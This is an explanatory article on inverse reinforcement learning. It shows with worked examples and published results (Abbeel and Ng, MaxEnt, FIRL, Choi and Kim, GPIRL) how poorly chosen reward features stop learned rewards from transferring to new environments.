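# How poor feature choice undermines the transfer of rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning

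## Inverse reinforcement learning, reward features, and a worked example of failed transfer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for better situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an algorithm observes an expert, often a human driver or a person guiding a robot, assumes that the expert pursues some reward reasonably well, and searches for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

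Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing when people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can specify it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, choice of lane and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down the right weights for these factors.

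A second attraction is transfer, the use of a reward learned in one place to choose behaviour in another. A copied habit ("turn left at this corner") is of little use in a town with different corners, but a reward ("short trips are good, collisions are very bad") still applies there. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). Many IRL algorithms build the reward from features, which are properties of the world that a designer selects beforehand, and how well the reward transfers depends on that selection. A reward built from the wrong features can reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly in the place where it was learned but lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

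### The inverse problem and its many solutions

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. An MDP also has a distribution of starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ. The domain is everything in the MDP except the reward function.

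A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is its expected total discounted reward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

In IRL, the learner is an algorithm that is given the domain and the expert's behaviour and infers the reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave algorithms for three versions of the problem. In the first, the learner is given the expert's whole policy and fits a separate reward to each of finitely many states. In the second, it is again given the whole policy, but the state space may be infinite, so it fits a weighted sum of features. In the third, which is the realistic version, it is given only a finite set of observed paths. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem in nearly the same way, as a search for the reward parameters that best explain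 a set of demonstrations. It also notes that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, which Ng and Russell called the key issue in all three versions.

A little algebra shows why. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert's policy chooses the actions, let Q be the matrix for some other action, and write the rewards of all states as a list r. The value v of each state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, v = r + γPv, and solving for v gives v = (I − γP)⁻¹r. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no alternative leads to better next states on average, so that Pv ≥ Qv in every state. Substituting for v gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved:

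(P − Q)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every alternative action.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out this derivation and point out the trivial solutions. If every state has the same reward c, then every state has the same value, c/(1 − γ), wherever the actions lead. The left-hand side is then zero, so the condition holds for every policy. A constant reward therefore explains a careful driver's behaviour and a drunk driver's equally well. There are also many non-trivial solutions. If r satisfies the inequalities then so does 2r, and a small change to r usually breaks none of them, so the behaviour only narrows the reward to a region of possibilities.

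To pick one reward from the many that fit the expert's behaviour, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the expert's action from the next-best action by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the designer, and the demonstrations contain no evidence for them. Zhu and colleagues ran the resulting optimisation on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, with the expert's complete optimal policy as input. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean identical up to scale), and its optimal policy agreed with the true optimal policy in 94% of cells. This is a good fit, but the recovered reward still differed somewhat from the true one, even though the learner had the right action for every cell.

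### Linear rewards and the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng

A feature is a number computed from a state, or from a state and an action: whether the car has just hit another car, say, or whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng collect the features of a state s in a list φ(s) and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The weights w express how much each feature matters and in which direction. The designer supplies φ, and the learner has to find w.

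Linearity pays off at once. Define the feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]. Since the weights are the same at every step, they can move outside the sum, and

value of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

So k numbers capture everything about a policy that affects its value, however many states there are. A learner can estimate these numbers for the expert by averaging over the observed paths.

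Abbeel and Ng derived a guarantee from this. Let μᴱ be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) are within a distance ε of μᴱ. The difference in true value between the expert and π is |w·μᴱ − w·μ(π)|, which is at most the length of w times ε. If w has length at most 1, the value of the learner's policy is within ε of the expert's. This bound holds for every such w, so the learner does not have to identify the true weights.

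Their algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds. In each round it finds weights under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the largest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the largest margin falls below ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, which picks one of them at random at the start of each run, then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

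The guarantee covers the policy but not the reward weights. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward. In one of their driving demonstrations, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting those in the way. The learned policy drove in the same style and collided about as often. Its weights were 0.81 for the middle lane and a slightly positive 0.009 for collisions, although the driver did not want to collide. The positive collision weight did no visible harm on that road. But in a new domain, the learner has no expert to match and has to rely on the weights, which the guarantee does not cover.

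The other condition is that the reward has a linear form. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) restate the result, saying that matching feature expectations is necessary and sufficient for matching the expert's performance if the expert's reward is linear in those features. Otherwise, two policies can agree on every listed feature and still differ in something important that isn't listed.

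The forum post *Goal completion* gives an example in which a rocket has to dock at a space station 36 squares away. Each turn before docking carries a penalty of 1, and each turn of hard acceleration carries a penalty of 10 because it makes the passengers uncomfortable. The expert accelerates gently for six turns and brakes gently for six. The learner's features include time and docking but not acceleration. If only time is penalised, the best policy docks in nine turns, eight of them under hard acceleration or braking. This is three turns too early to match the expert's features, so the learner randomises between two policies. With probability γ³ it docks in the fast, uncomfortable way, and otherwise it accelerates at random and never docks. Docking three turns later multiplies the discounted reward for docking by γ³, and docking early with probability γ³ has the same effect on the expected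 reward, so the learner matches the expert's features exactly while behaving nothing like the expert. The post points out that more demonstrations from more starting points would not fix this, because the features would still omit acceleration.

Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover term, the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest leftover in any state. They call this graceful degradation, which is accurate as long as the leftover is small. In the rocket example, it is ten times the penalty for a turn. The bound also covers only a single domain, so a leftover that is zero in every state where the learner trained may still be large in states that exist only in another domain.

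### The maximum entropy model

Real experts make mistakes, and then no single policy need be optimal for any sensible reward. Ziebart and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption of perfect behaviour with a probabilistic one. In their model, maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt), the probability of a path ζ grows exponentially with its total reward. For deterministic dynamics the formula is

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

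where f(ζ) is the sum of the features along the path and Z(w) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Among all distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature counts, this one adds no further preferences of its own, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to.

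The learner uses gradient ascent to find the weights that make the observed paths most probable. The gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the counts that the model currently predicts, so the weights stop changing when the two agree. MaxEnt is thus another way to match features, and it has the same guarantee, subject to the same condition on the feature list. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a refinement of MaxEnt the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

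MaxEnt removes some of the ambiguity described above. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the common claim that a constant reward always fits is false under maximum entropy. When all paths have the same length, a constant reward predicts that the expert chooses among them at random, which a purposeful expert does not do. How often the expert errs also becomes informative, because mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. MaxEnt does not help with a property that the features do not express.

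### Why rewards need features, and four ways features go wrong

Storing a separate reward for each state, as in a table, avoids the need to choose features. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case of one feature per state-action pair, which can represent any reward function. But such a reward cannot transfer to a new environment. A table of rewards for the cells of one grid has no entries for the cells of another, and nothing in it relates the old cells to the new ones. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, make this point about fitting each state's reward directly to the data: the result is unlikely to have meaningful structure and "would not be portable to novel state spaces". In the rocket's world, with the full range of accelerations, the table would have 70,000 entries, and *Goal completion* warns that a reward so overfitted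 could go badly wrong in a more general situation.

Features get around this because the learner can compute them for states that no one has visited. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments and described each segment with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They learned one set of weights from the recorded trips of 25 taxi drivers. These weights assign a reward to every segment on the map, including any that no taxi used, and apply to every destination. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a simple fastest-route model. The same weights could also assign rewards to roads in another city, but they would work there only if drivers cared about the same 22 features to the same degree, which the study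 did not test.

Using features does not by itself guarantee that a reward will transfer, though. In another experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid into 64 blocks and used one feature per block, such as "the agent is in block 17". These features are correct for that grid, but they identify places rather than properties, so on a grid with the rewards elsewhere they would be as useless as a table of rewards for each location.

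A set of features can fail in four ways.

- It can have a missing feature: the true reward depends on some property that the features do not express, as with the rocket's acceleration.
- It can contain a proxy feature, one that coincides with a relevant property in the training domain without being that property.
- It can lack a composite feature that the reward needs, such as "fast and near police", which holds only when both parts hold and which a weighted sum of the parts cannot reproduce.
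- It can be crowded with distractor features, on which the true reward does not depend.

The learner can give distractors a weight of zero, but it needs data to learn that it should. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem, the number of demonstrations that suffices grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of features. In their 64-block grid, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which blocks carried any reward. For MaxEnt, Ziebart and colleagues cite a weaker, logarithmic dependence on the number of features. These results concern performance in the training domain. A distractor that happens to correlate with a relevant feature causes a different problem, which more demonstrations of the same sort will not fix.

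Levine and colleagues expected algorithms that do not use the correct features to do poorly in new environments "even if they perform well on the training environment". They measured this with the expected value difference, which is the value of the policy that is optimal for the true reward minus the value of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, both computed under the true reward. The difference is zero if the learner behaves optimally, whatever its reward weights are. The losses in the following example are undiscounted expected value differences.

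### Mud and darkness

In this example, a walker crosses a grid to a destination, where the trip ends. The true reward is −1 for each step and a further −5 for each muddy cell. In the training domain, the expert can take a clean road of 6 steps, worth −6, or a shortcut of 4 steps with one muddy cell, worth −4 − 5 = −9, so the expert takes the road. In this domain, all the muddy cells happen to be dark, and no other cells are.

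Learner 1 has two features, the number of steps and the number of dark cells. It fits the expert's choice with weights of −1 and −5. Its score equals the true value for every route in the training domain, so no test there could reveal a fault.

Then it moves to a new domain, where a paved path runs under trees and another path crosses a muddy field in full sun.

| Route | Steps | Muddy cells | Dark cells | True value | Learner 1's score |
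|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: road | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Training: short cut | 4 | 1 | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| New: shaded paved path | 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −14 |
| New: sunny path | 6 | 1 | 0 | −11 | −6 |

Learner 1 takes the sunny path and walks through the mud. That trip has a true value of −11, while the path it avoided has a true value of −4, so the learner loses 7.

Other weights would not have prevented the error. With the step weight fixed at −1 and a darkness weight of d, the road scores higher than the short cut in training when −6 > −4 + d, or d < −2. In the new domain, the sunny path scores higher than the shaded one when −6 > −4 + 2d, or d < −1. Any d below −2 is also below −1, so every weight that fits the training choice produces the same error.

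MaxEnt does no better. Under the true reward, the road is worth 3 more than the short cut, so an expert who makes errors in the way MaxEnt assumes takes the road on about 95% of trips. With the step weight held at −1, Learner 1 can infer from that frequency that d is almost exactly −5. The extra data give it a precise estimate of a dislike of darkness that the expert does not have.

A demonstration in a domain where mud and darkness do not coincide would help. Suppose the expert also walks through the new domain and takes the shaded path. With a step weight of −1, that choice requires d to be above −1, while the training choice requires d to be below −2. No value of d satisfies both, so the designer at least learns that something is wrong with the features. This conflict depends on the assumption that steps reduce the reward. If the learner may choose the sign of the step weight, then +1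 per step and +1.5 per dark cell fit both choices, with totals of 6 against 5.5 in training and 7 against 6 in the new domain, but that reward sends the walker along the longest and darkest route available.

Learner 2 has no feature for mud, not even a proxy, and counts only steps. In training it sees the expert choose 6 steps over 4. Apart from a weight of zero, which fits any behavior, it can explain this choice only by a positive weight on steps, which makes longer trips better. (Trips here end on arrival, so a constant reward per step favors longer trips, whereas it was neutral in the endless process above.) Given the 95% frequency, MaxEnt would set the weight at +1.5 per step. In the second domain, which has no mud, Learner 2 is offered routes of 3 and 9 steps, takes the longer one and loses 6. Leaving out mud corrupted the weight on steps, a correct feature, because that weight had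 to account for a choice the mud had caused.

Learner 3 has exactly the features of the true reward, steps and mud. In the shaded-path domain, it chooses correctly with any mud weight that fits the training choice. But correct features do not by themselves determine the weights. If each step has a weight of −1, a single choice by a flawless expert shows only that the mud weight is below −2. If the learner settles on −3, it will take a 4-step short cut with one muddy cell instead of a clean 8-step road, and lose 1 unit of true reward. If it settles on −20, it will walk 15 clean steps to avoid the same short cut, and lose 6.

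Further demonstrations can narrow the range if they involve a different choice. If the expert prefers the muddy short cut to a clean road of 10 steps, the mud weight must lie between −6 and −2. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment leaves the reward undetermined, but that if the expert randomises as MaxEnt assumes, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant. The ambiguity matters most when the dynamics change, because rewards learned under one set of dynamics transfer to only some others, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

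Learner 3 has darkness, a distractor, as a feature alongside mud. On each training route the mud count equals the darkness count, so the two weights have the same gradient in MaxEnt and stay equal if they start equal. With the step weight again held at −1, the learner splits the −5 evenly between mud and darkness, −2.5 each. In the new domain, the shaded path scores −4 − 5 = −9 and the sunny path scores −6 − 2.5 = −8.5. The learner therefore takes the sunny path, crosses the mud and loses 7, as Learner 1 did, even though its features include mud, the correct one.

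## Highway driving with many irrelevant features

In the mud example, a single distractor sent Learner 3 the wrong way. Real lists of candidate features are much longer, because a designer who does not know which properties matter tends to include every one that might. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) compared several IRL algorithms on a simulated highway with many distractors. The two expert drivers followed rules that depend on composite features, which the list did not contain. The paper's own algorithm, FIRL (feature construction for IRL), selects the relevant features from the list and combines them.

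### The road and the two drivers

The learner controls a car that can travel at speeds from 1 to 4 and shares the highway with other vehicles, including police. Choi and Kim (2013) later ran a version of the simulator and described it in detail in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, the highway has three lanes and all the other vehicles travel at speed 1. Each of those vehicles is either a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The learner's car can change speed or move one lane left or right, and each of these manoeuvres fails with probability 0.3.

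Levine and colleagues' two experts both like to drive fast, but the "lawful" driver does not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" driver does not speed near police cars.

The learner receives component features, which are simple properties such as "the speed is 1" or "the car is in the middle lane". Choi and Kim's version has 31 of them: four for the speed, three for the lane, and 24 for the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind (within 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5). Their expert resembles the outlaw, driving as fast as possible but avoiding speeds 3 and 4 within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. Six features are enough to state that rule (the four speeds, and "within 2" for police cars and for police motorcycles), so the other 25 are distractors.

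### A rule that no weighted sum can express

Suppose the outlaw's true reward is 1 for driving fast on a clear road, 0 for driving slowly anywhere, and −5 for driving fast near police. A linear learner with the two features "fast" and "police nearby" has to write this as

r = w₁ · fast + w₂ · police.

Driving fast on a clear road is worth 1, so w₁ = 1. Driving slowly near police is worth 0, so w₂ = 0. Driving fast near police is then worth 1 + 0 = 1, when it should be worth −5.

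The weight w₁ is the reward for going fast instead of slow, and it is the same everywhere, so it cannot encourage speeding in general while discouraging it near police. Changing w₂ does not help, because a negative weight on being near police lowers the reward there at any speed. Since police vehicles travel at speed 1, the quickest way to escape that penalty is to accelerate past them. Adding the composite feature "fast and near police" with a weight of −6 solves the problem. With w₁ = 1, the reward for going fast instead of slow becomes 1 − 6 = −5 near police and remains 1 elsewhere.

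A linear reward can nevertheless look correct on the training road. Suppose a lawful driver's true reward is 1 for driving fast in the left or middle lane, −5 for driving fast in the right lane, and 0 for driving slowly. A linear learner might learn +1 for "fast" and −3 for "right lane". Under either reward, the best policy on an open road is to drive fast and stay out of the right lane, so the expert's behaviour there would not reveal the error. Now suppose roadworks close the other two lanes. The expert would slow down, because driving fast in the right lane earns −5 and driving slowly earns 0. A car using the linear reward would speed through the roadworks, because it earns −2 for driving fast and −3 for driving slowly.

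A designer who knew the rule could add the missing composite by hand, but adding every possible composite is impractical. Each of the 31 component features can appear in a conjunction, appear negated, or be left out, so there are up to 3³¹ (about 600 trillion) conjunctions. Many of these are contradictory or redundant, and nearly all the rest are distractors.

### How FIRL builds composite features

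Levine and colleagues avoid listing the conjunctions by constructing only those that help to explain the expert's behaviour. FIRL alternates between two steps.

The first step is an optimisation. It temporarily ignores the rule that rewards must be weighted sums of features and gives each state a reward of its own. Among the rewards R that make the expert's actions optimal, it looks for the one closest to what the current features Φ can already express:

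minimise ‖R − proj(R)‖², subject to the expert's actions being optimal under R,

where proj(R) is the weighted sum of the current features that comes nearest to R. Where the features suffice, R stays close to a weighted sum of them. Where they don't, R has to depart from it, and the departures show which distinctions the features lack.

The second step fits a regression tree to R. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the component features to sort the states into groups called leaves, and it assigns each leaf the average reward of its states. The conjunction of answers leading to a leaf, such as "fast, and police nearby", becomes a composite feature. These composite features replace the old features, and the first step runs again. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the process begins with no features, and the fitting step searches for a minimal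 tree whose rewards are consistent with the demonstrations.

In a simplified case, an outlaw driver passes 100 places, 20 of them near police, and chooses at each whether to drive fast or slowly. No choice affects later ones. The learned reward must be at least 1 higher for the expert's choice than for the alternative, since otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit the expert's choices.

In the first round there are no features, so the closest reward is the smallest one. It gives +0.5 to the expert's choice at each place and −0.5 to the alternative. Driving fast gets +0.5 at the 80 clear places and −0.5 at the 20 places near police, and driving slowly gets the reverse. A tree that splits only on speed averages these to +0.3 for fast and −0.3 for slow. The driver would then speed past the police, contrary to the demonstrations, so the tree needs another split. Splitting the fast branch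 by whether police are nearby gives +0.5 for a clear road and −0.5 near police. The slow branch keeps its −0.3, which lies between the two, so the fitted reward is now higher for the expert's choice at all 100 places. The tree has three leaves: slow, fast on a clear road, and fast near police.

In the second round, rewards of 0, 1 and −1 for these three features meet the requirement exactly, so R is a weighted sum of the features.

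The same procedure excludes distractors. If a civilian car is nearby equally often with and without police, the average reward is the same whether or not such a car is there. A question about civilian cars would not improve the fit, so the tree does not include one. With only a few demonstrations, however, civilian cars might by chance have been close mostly when police were, and the question could then look useful.

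### Results for the two drivers

Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and with maximum margin planning (MMP), a linear method from 2006. MMP searches for weights that give the expert's path more reward than every other path, with a larger margin for paths that differ more from it. During training, it adds a bonus for departing from the expert's path, so the weights must make the expert's path score higher despite the bonus.

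The project page for FIRL adds a comparison with MMPBoost, an extension of MMP that also constructs features. MMPBoost first learns a linear reward and computes the best path under that reward plus the bonus. It then trains a classifier to distinguish states on this path from states on the expert's path, and adds the classifier's output as a new feature. The classifiers were decision trees of depth 5, which can express a conjunction of two properties. But MMPBoost starts from all the component features and has no step for discarding the irrelevant ones.

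The researchers also gave MMPBoost a rudimentary form of feature selection by starting it from a single feature and letting the classifiers add the others. MMPBoost (S) started from "the speed is 1", which they chose because the other algorithms wrongly drove at that speed. They expected this variant to do best. MMPBoost (L) started from "the car is in the middle lane". Standard MMPBoost ran for 8 rounds and the two variants for 16.

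In the table below, misprediction is the percentage of cases in which the learned policy's action differs from the expert's, and distance is how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from the expert's.

| Policy | Lawful: misprediction | Lawful: distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
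| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

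FIRL comes close to both experts in speed, while MMP barely exceeds the minimum speed of 1. The methods differ much less in misprediction, with FIRL disagreeing with the lawful driver in 22.9% of cases and MMP in 27.0%. But FIRL's feature expectations are less than a quarter as far from the lawful driver's as MMP's are, so many of its disagreements are probably harmless, such as changing lanes a moment earlier on an empty stretch.

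Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does nearly as badly as the random policy, even on distance, which it is designed to reduce. Its guarantee requires more demonstrations as the number of features grows.

Standard MMPBoost does no better than MMP, although it can build composite features. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant features, which keep MMPBoost from learning a reasonable reward in the first place. In their videos, the MMPBoost car drives a short distance, then slows to speed 1 and stays at that speed, as the MMP car does.

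MMPBoost (S) is the more instructive failure. Its lawful policy matches the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places, and its outlaw policy drives somewhat faster than the outlaw expert. But both policies break the rule they were meant to learn: the lawful one sometimes drives fast in the right lane, and the outlaw one often drives fast when police are close. Starting from "the speed is 1" lets the algorithm penalise crawling, which is enough to raise the average speed. Both experts' rules are about where the car drives fast, which average speed doesn't measure.

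The classifiers could in principle have supplied the missing composite. Levine and colleagues suggest that they did not because each classifier compares only two paths, the expert's and the current best one. Two paths through traffic differ in many ways, and with dozens of component features to choose from, a tree can often separate them by which vehicles happened to be nearby, without using "fast in the right lane". FIRL's optimisation step covers the whole state space, so it accounts for how a new feature would affect the reward in states on neither path. They offer this explanation as an intuition and leave a thorough analysis to future work. They also ran the comparison themselves, and although they tried a variety of settings for MMPBoost, someone with more of a stake in it might have found better ones.

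### Which results come from a new road

According to the project page, the videos of FIRL, MMP, Abbeel and Ng's method and the experts show a stretch of highway not used in training. These videos are the study's clearest evidence of transfer. On the new stretch, MMP's policy drops to speed 1, while Levine and colleagues describe FIRL as reproducing the experts' policies accurately. The page has no information on which road was used for the table's figures or the MMPBoost videos. The table therefore shows how well each method imitates the two drivers, but it may not measure transfer.

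A new stretch of the same highway is also a fairly mild test, because the traffic is arranged differently but the lanes, kinds of vehicle and rules of movement stay the same. A distractor that coincided with the police by chance on the training road will probably not do so on the new one, so a reward that depends on it should start to fail. The test would not detect a proxy that correlates with the relevant property on every stretch of this highway.

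In their abstract, Levine and colleagues go further, saying that the features can be used to transfer the reward to "any novel environment on which the component features are well defined". The reward can be computed in any such environment, but it may not lead to good behaviour there. Darkness was well defined in the walker's new domain, yet the transferred reward led the walker straight through the mud. FIRL can build a missing composite feature and drop an irrelevant one, but if the list of components has no feature for mud, no conjunction of the others is guaranteed to identify mud in a new place.

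### Choi and Kim's Bayesian version

Choi and Kim kept the conjunctions but replaced the regression tree with a probabilistic model. Their prior over sets of composite features favours using few component features and few composites, without fixing the number of composites in advance. The method goes through the components one at a time. Each is more likely to be added to a composite that already contains many others, with a small chance of starting a new one. Each component added to a composite is negated with probability one half.

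The algorithm also uses a model of the expert, in which the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's long-run value. It then samples many combinations of composites and weights, keeping those that are plausible under the prior and explain the demonstrations well. Because the model allows for occasional mistakes, a few bad actions by the expert need not distort the learned reward.

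Choi and Kim also allow several composite features to hold in a state at once, and add up their weights. Under FIRL, each state has exactly one composite feature, because the leaves of the tree do not overlap. If two separate considerations affect the reward, the tree therefore needs a leaf for every combination of them.

Choi and Kim's main test domain was objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid of cells containing coloured objects, in which the features describe the distance to the nearest object of each colour. The true reward is 1 within 3 cells of colour 1 and within 2 of colour 2, −2 within 3 cells of colour 1 but not within 2 of colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. To test transfer, they generated 10 random training grids and, for each one, measured the expected value difference of the learned reward on 10 more random grids. Their method had a lower expected value difference than FIRL, which they attribute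 mainly to FIRL's restriction to one composite feature per state. Their method found 4 composite features, while FIRL produced 21.

The four learned features are worth a closer look:

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | within 3 of colour 1, and within 2 of colour 2 |
| −11.53 | within 3 of colour 1, and not within 2 of colour 2 |
| −7.29 | within 3 of colour 1, not within 2 of colour 2, and within 9 of colour 3 |
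| 0.51 | not within 9 of colour 3 |

The first two are exactly the composites in the true reward. The other two include colour 3, which is a distractor. Relative to a neutral cell, the penalty for a bad cell should be twice the bonus for a good cell. The learned ratio is (11.53 + 7.29) / 8.61, or about 2.2, near colour 3 and 11.53 / 8.61, or about 1.3, far from it. The learned reward ranks good, neutral and bad cells correctly everywhere, so the distractor doesn't harm simple choices. But it could change a close decision about whether to cross a bad cell to reach a good one when colour 3 is far away.

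On the highway, Choi and Kim trained on 200 steps of driving by their police-avoiding expert and averaged the results over 10 random instances. Their method again did better than FIRL, whose learned reward they found to be very different from the true one. Their method did slightly worse than the Gaussian process method that Levine and colleagues published in 2011, which fits a nonlinear reward without explicitly constructing composites. FIRL's poor results here conflict with its good results in 2010. The conflict is hard to resolve because the two studies used different versions of the highway and different measures, and Choi and Kim were testing a rival method. But it suggests that FIRL's ability to find the right composites depends a good deal on the set-up.

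Both methods still need a person to supply the component features. Choi and Kim call it a "small assumption" that a domain expert provides every indicator that might influence the reward. This assumption is easy to satisfy on a simulated highway, because the researchers wrote the true reward and knew what to include. Choi and Kim also applied their method to 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, where nobody knows the true reward. They supplied road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way status and turning angle, so the features left out anything else that matters to a taxi driver.

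### Selecting features automatically

Two papers from 2024 generate candidate features from the raw state instead of using a hand-made list. The first, *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024), takes as candidates each number that describes the state, such as an angle or a speed, and all squares and pairwise products of these numbers. A state of d numbers yields d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates. The products play a role similar to that of FIRL's conjunctions, since a weight on "speed × closeness to police" lets the value of speed depend on whether police are near. Matching the expert's averages on all these candidates amounts to matching the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

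Under maximum entropy IRL, the logarithm of a path's probability equals its total reward plus a constant. To select from the candidate features, the method estimates each demonstrated path's probability from how densely the demonstrations cover its states. It then ranks the candidates by how strongly they correlate with the logarithm of this estimate and keeps the top ones. MaxEnt learns the weights of these features.

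The researchers tested the method on three standard control problems, and balancing a pole on a moving cart shows the benefit of selection most clearly. The score is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The selected features led to a score of 454.9, compared with 114.7 for all candidates together, 92.9 for features picked by hand, and 8.4 for the raw state alone. As in the highway task, using too many features greatly reduced performance, and the researchers suggest noise or spurious correlations as the cause. In the other two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and raising a two-link arm, using every candidate worked about as well as selecting among them.

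The second paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), extends the candidate features to third-order terms and estimates the probability of each state given the previous one. On four simulated walking and running robots, this method learned rewards with only 10 to 20 parameters. The resulting policies scored 73% to 81% of the expert's total on three robots and slightly more than the expert on the fourth.

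Both papers compute these scores on the tasks the expert demonstrated, varying only the starting positions, so the scores don't measure transfer to new domains. Baimukashev and colleagues say their rewards are robust to changed dynamics because the rewards depend only on the state, but they cite earlier work for this claim, and these scores don't test it.

The selection step will probably have trouble distinguishing a proxy from the property it stands for, because it scores a feature by how well it predicts where the expert went in the training domain, and both predict that equally well. For example, darkness and mud would have received identical scores in the walker's training domain.

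## Objectworld and highway tests on new random environments

In 2011, Levine and colleagues measured transfer directly. They learned a reward in one randomly generated environment, used it to choose behaviour there and in several new random environments, and compared the losses. On a highway with a rule against speeding near police, the tested methods had fairly similar losses on the training road but very different losses on new roads. Their method, Gaussian process IRL (GPIRL), did best on both.

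### How GPIRL represents a reward

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that does not assume a fixed formula such as a weighted sum. A rule called the kernel sets how strongly the function's values at any two points are correlated. Values at nearby points are strongly correlated, so knowing the function at a few points helps predict its values nearby but helps little with points far away.

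In GPIRL, the function is the reward and each point is a list of feature values. For two states with feature lists x and y, the kernel is

k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σ λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²),

where β is the overall variance of the reward and λₖ is a relevance weight for feature k. If λₖ is zero, two states that differ only in feature k must have the same reward. If λₖ is large, their rewards can differ freely.

In the outlaw driver example, "police nearby" and "civilian car nearby" can each be coded as 1 or 0. With β = 1 and relevance weights of 4 for police and 0 for civilian cars, two states that differ only in whether police are nearby have a correlation of exp(−2), or about 0.14, so their rewards are nearly independent. Two states that differ only in civilian cars have a correlation of 1. The kernel also compares all the features together, so the effect of speed can depend on whether police are nearby,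 which a weighted sum of the two features doesn't allow.

Ordinary Gaussian process regression starts from observed values of the function. An IRL algorithm observes only actions, so GPIRL treats the rewards at a set of reference states as unknowns. These are the states that the expert visited plus some random others. The algorithm then searches for the rewards u and the relevance weights that together maximise

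log P(demonstrations | rewards) + log P(rewards | kernel).

The first term uses MaxEnt's model of the expert and measures how well the rewards explain the demonstrations. The second term equals −½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K|, plus a constant and a prior on the kernel's settings. The matrix K contains the kernel value for every pair of reference states. This second term favours simple kernels that are consistent with the rewards.

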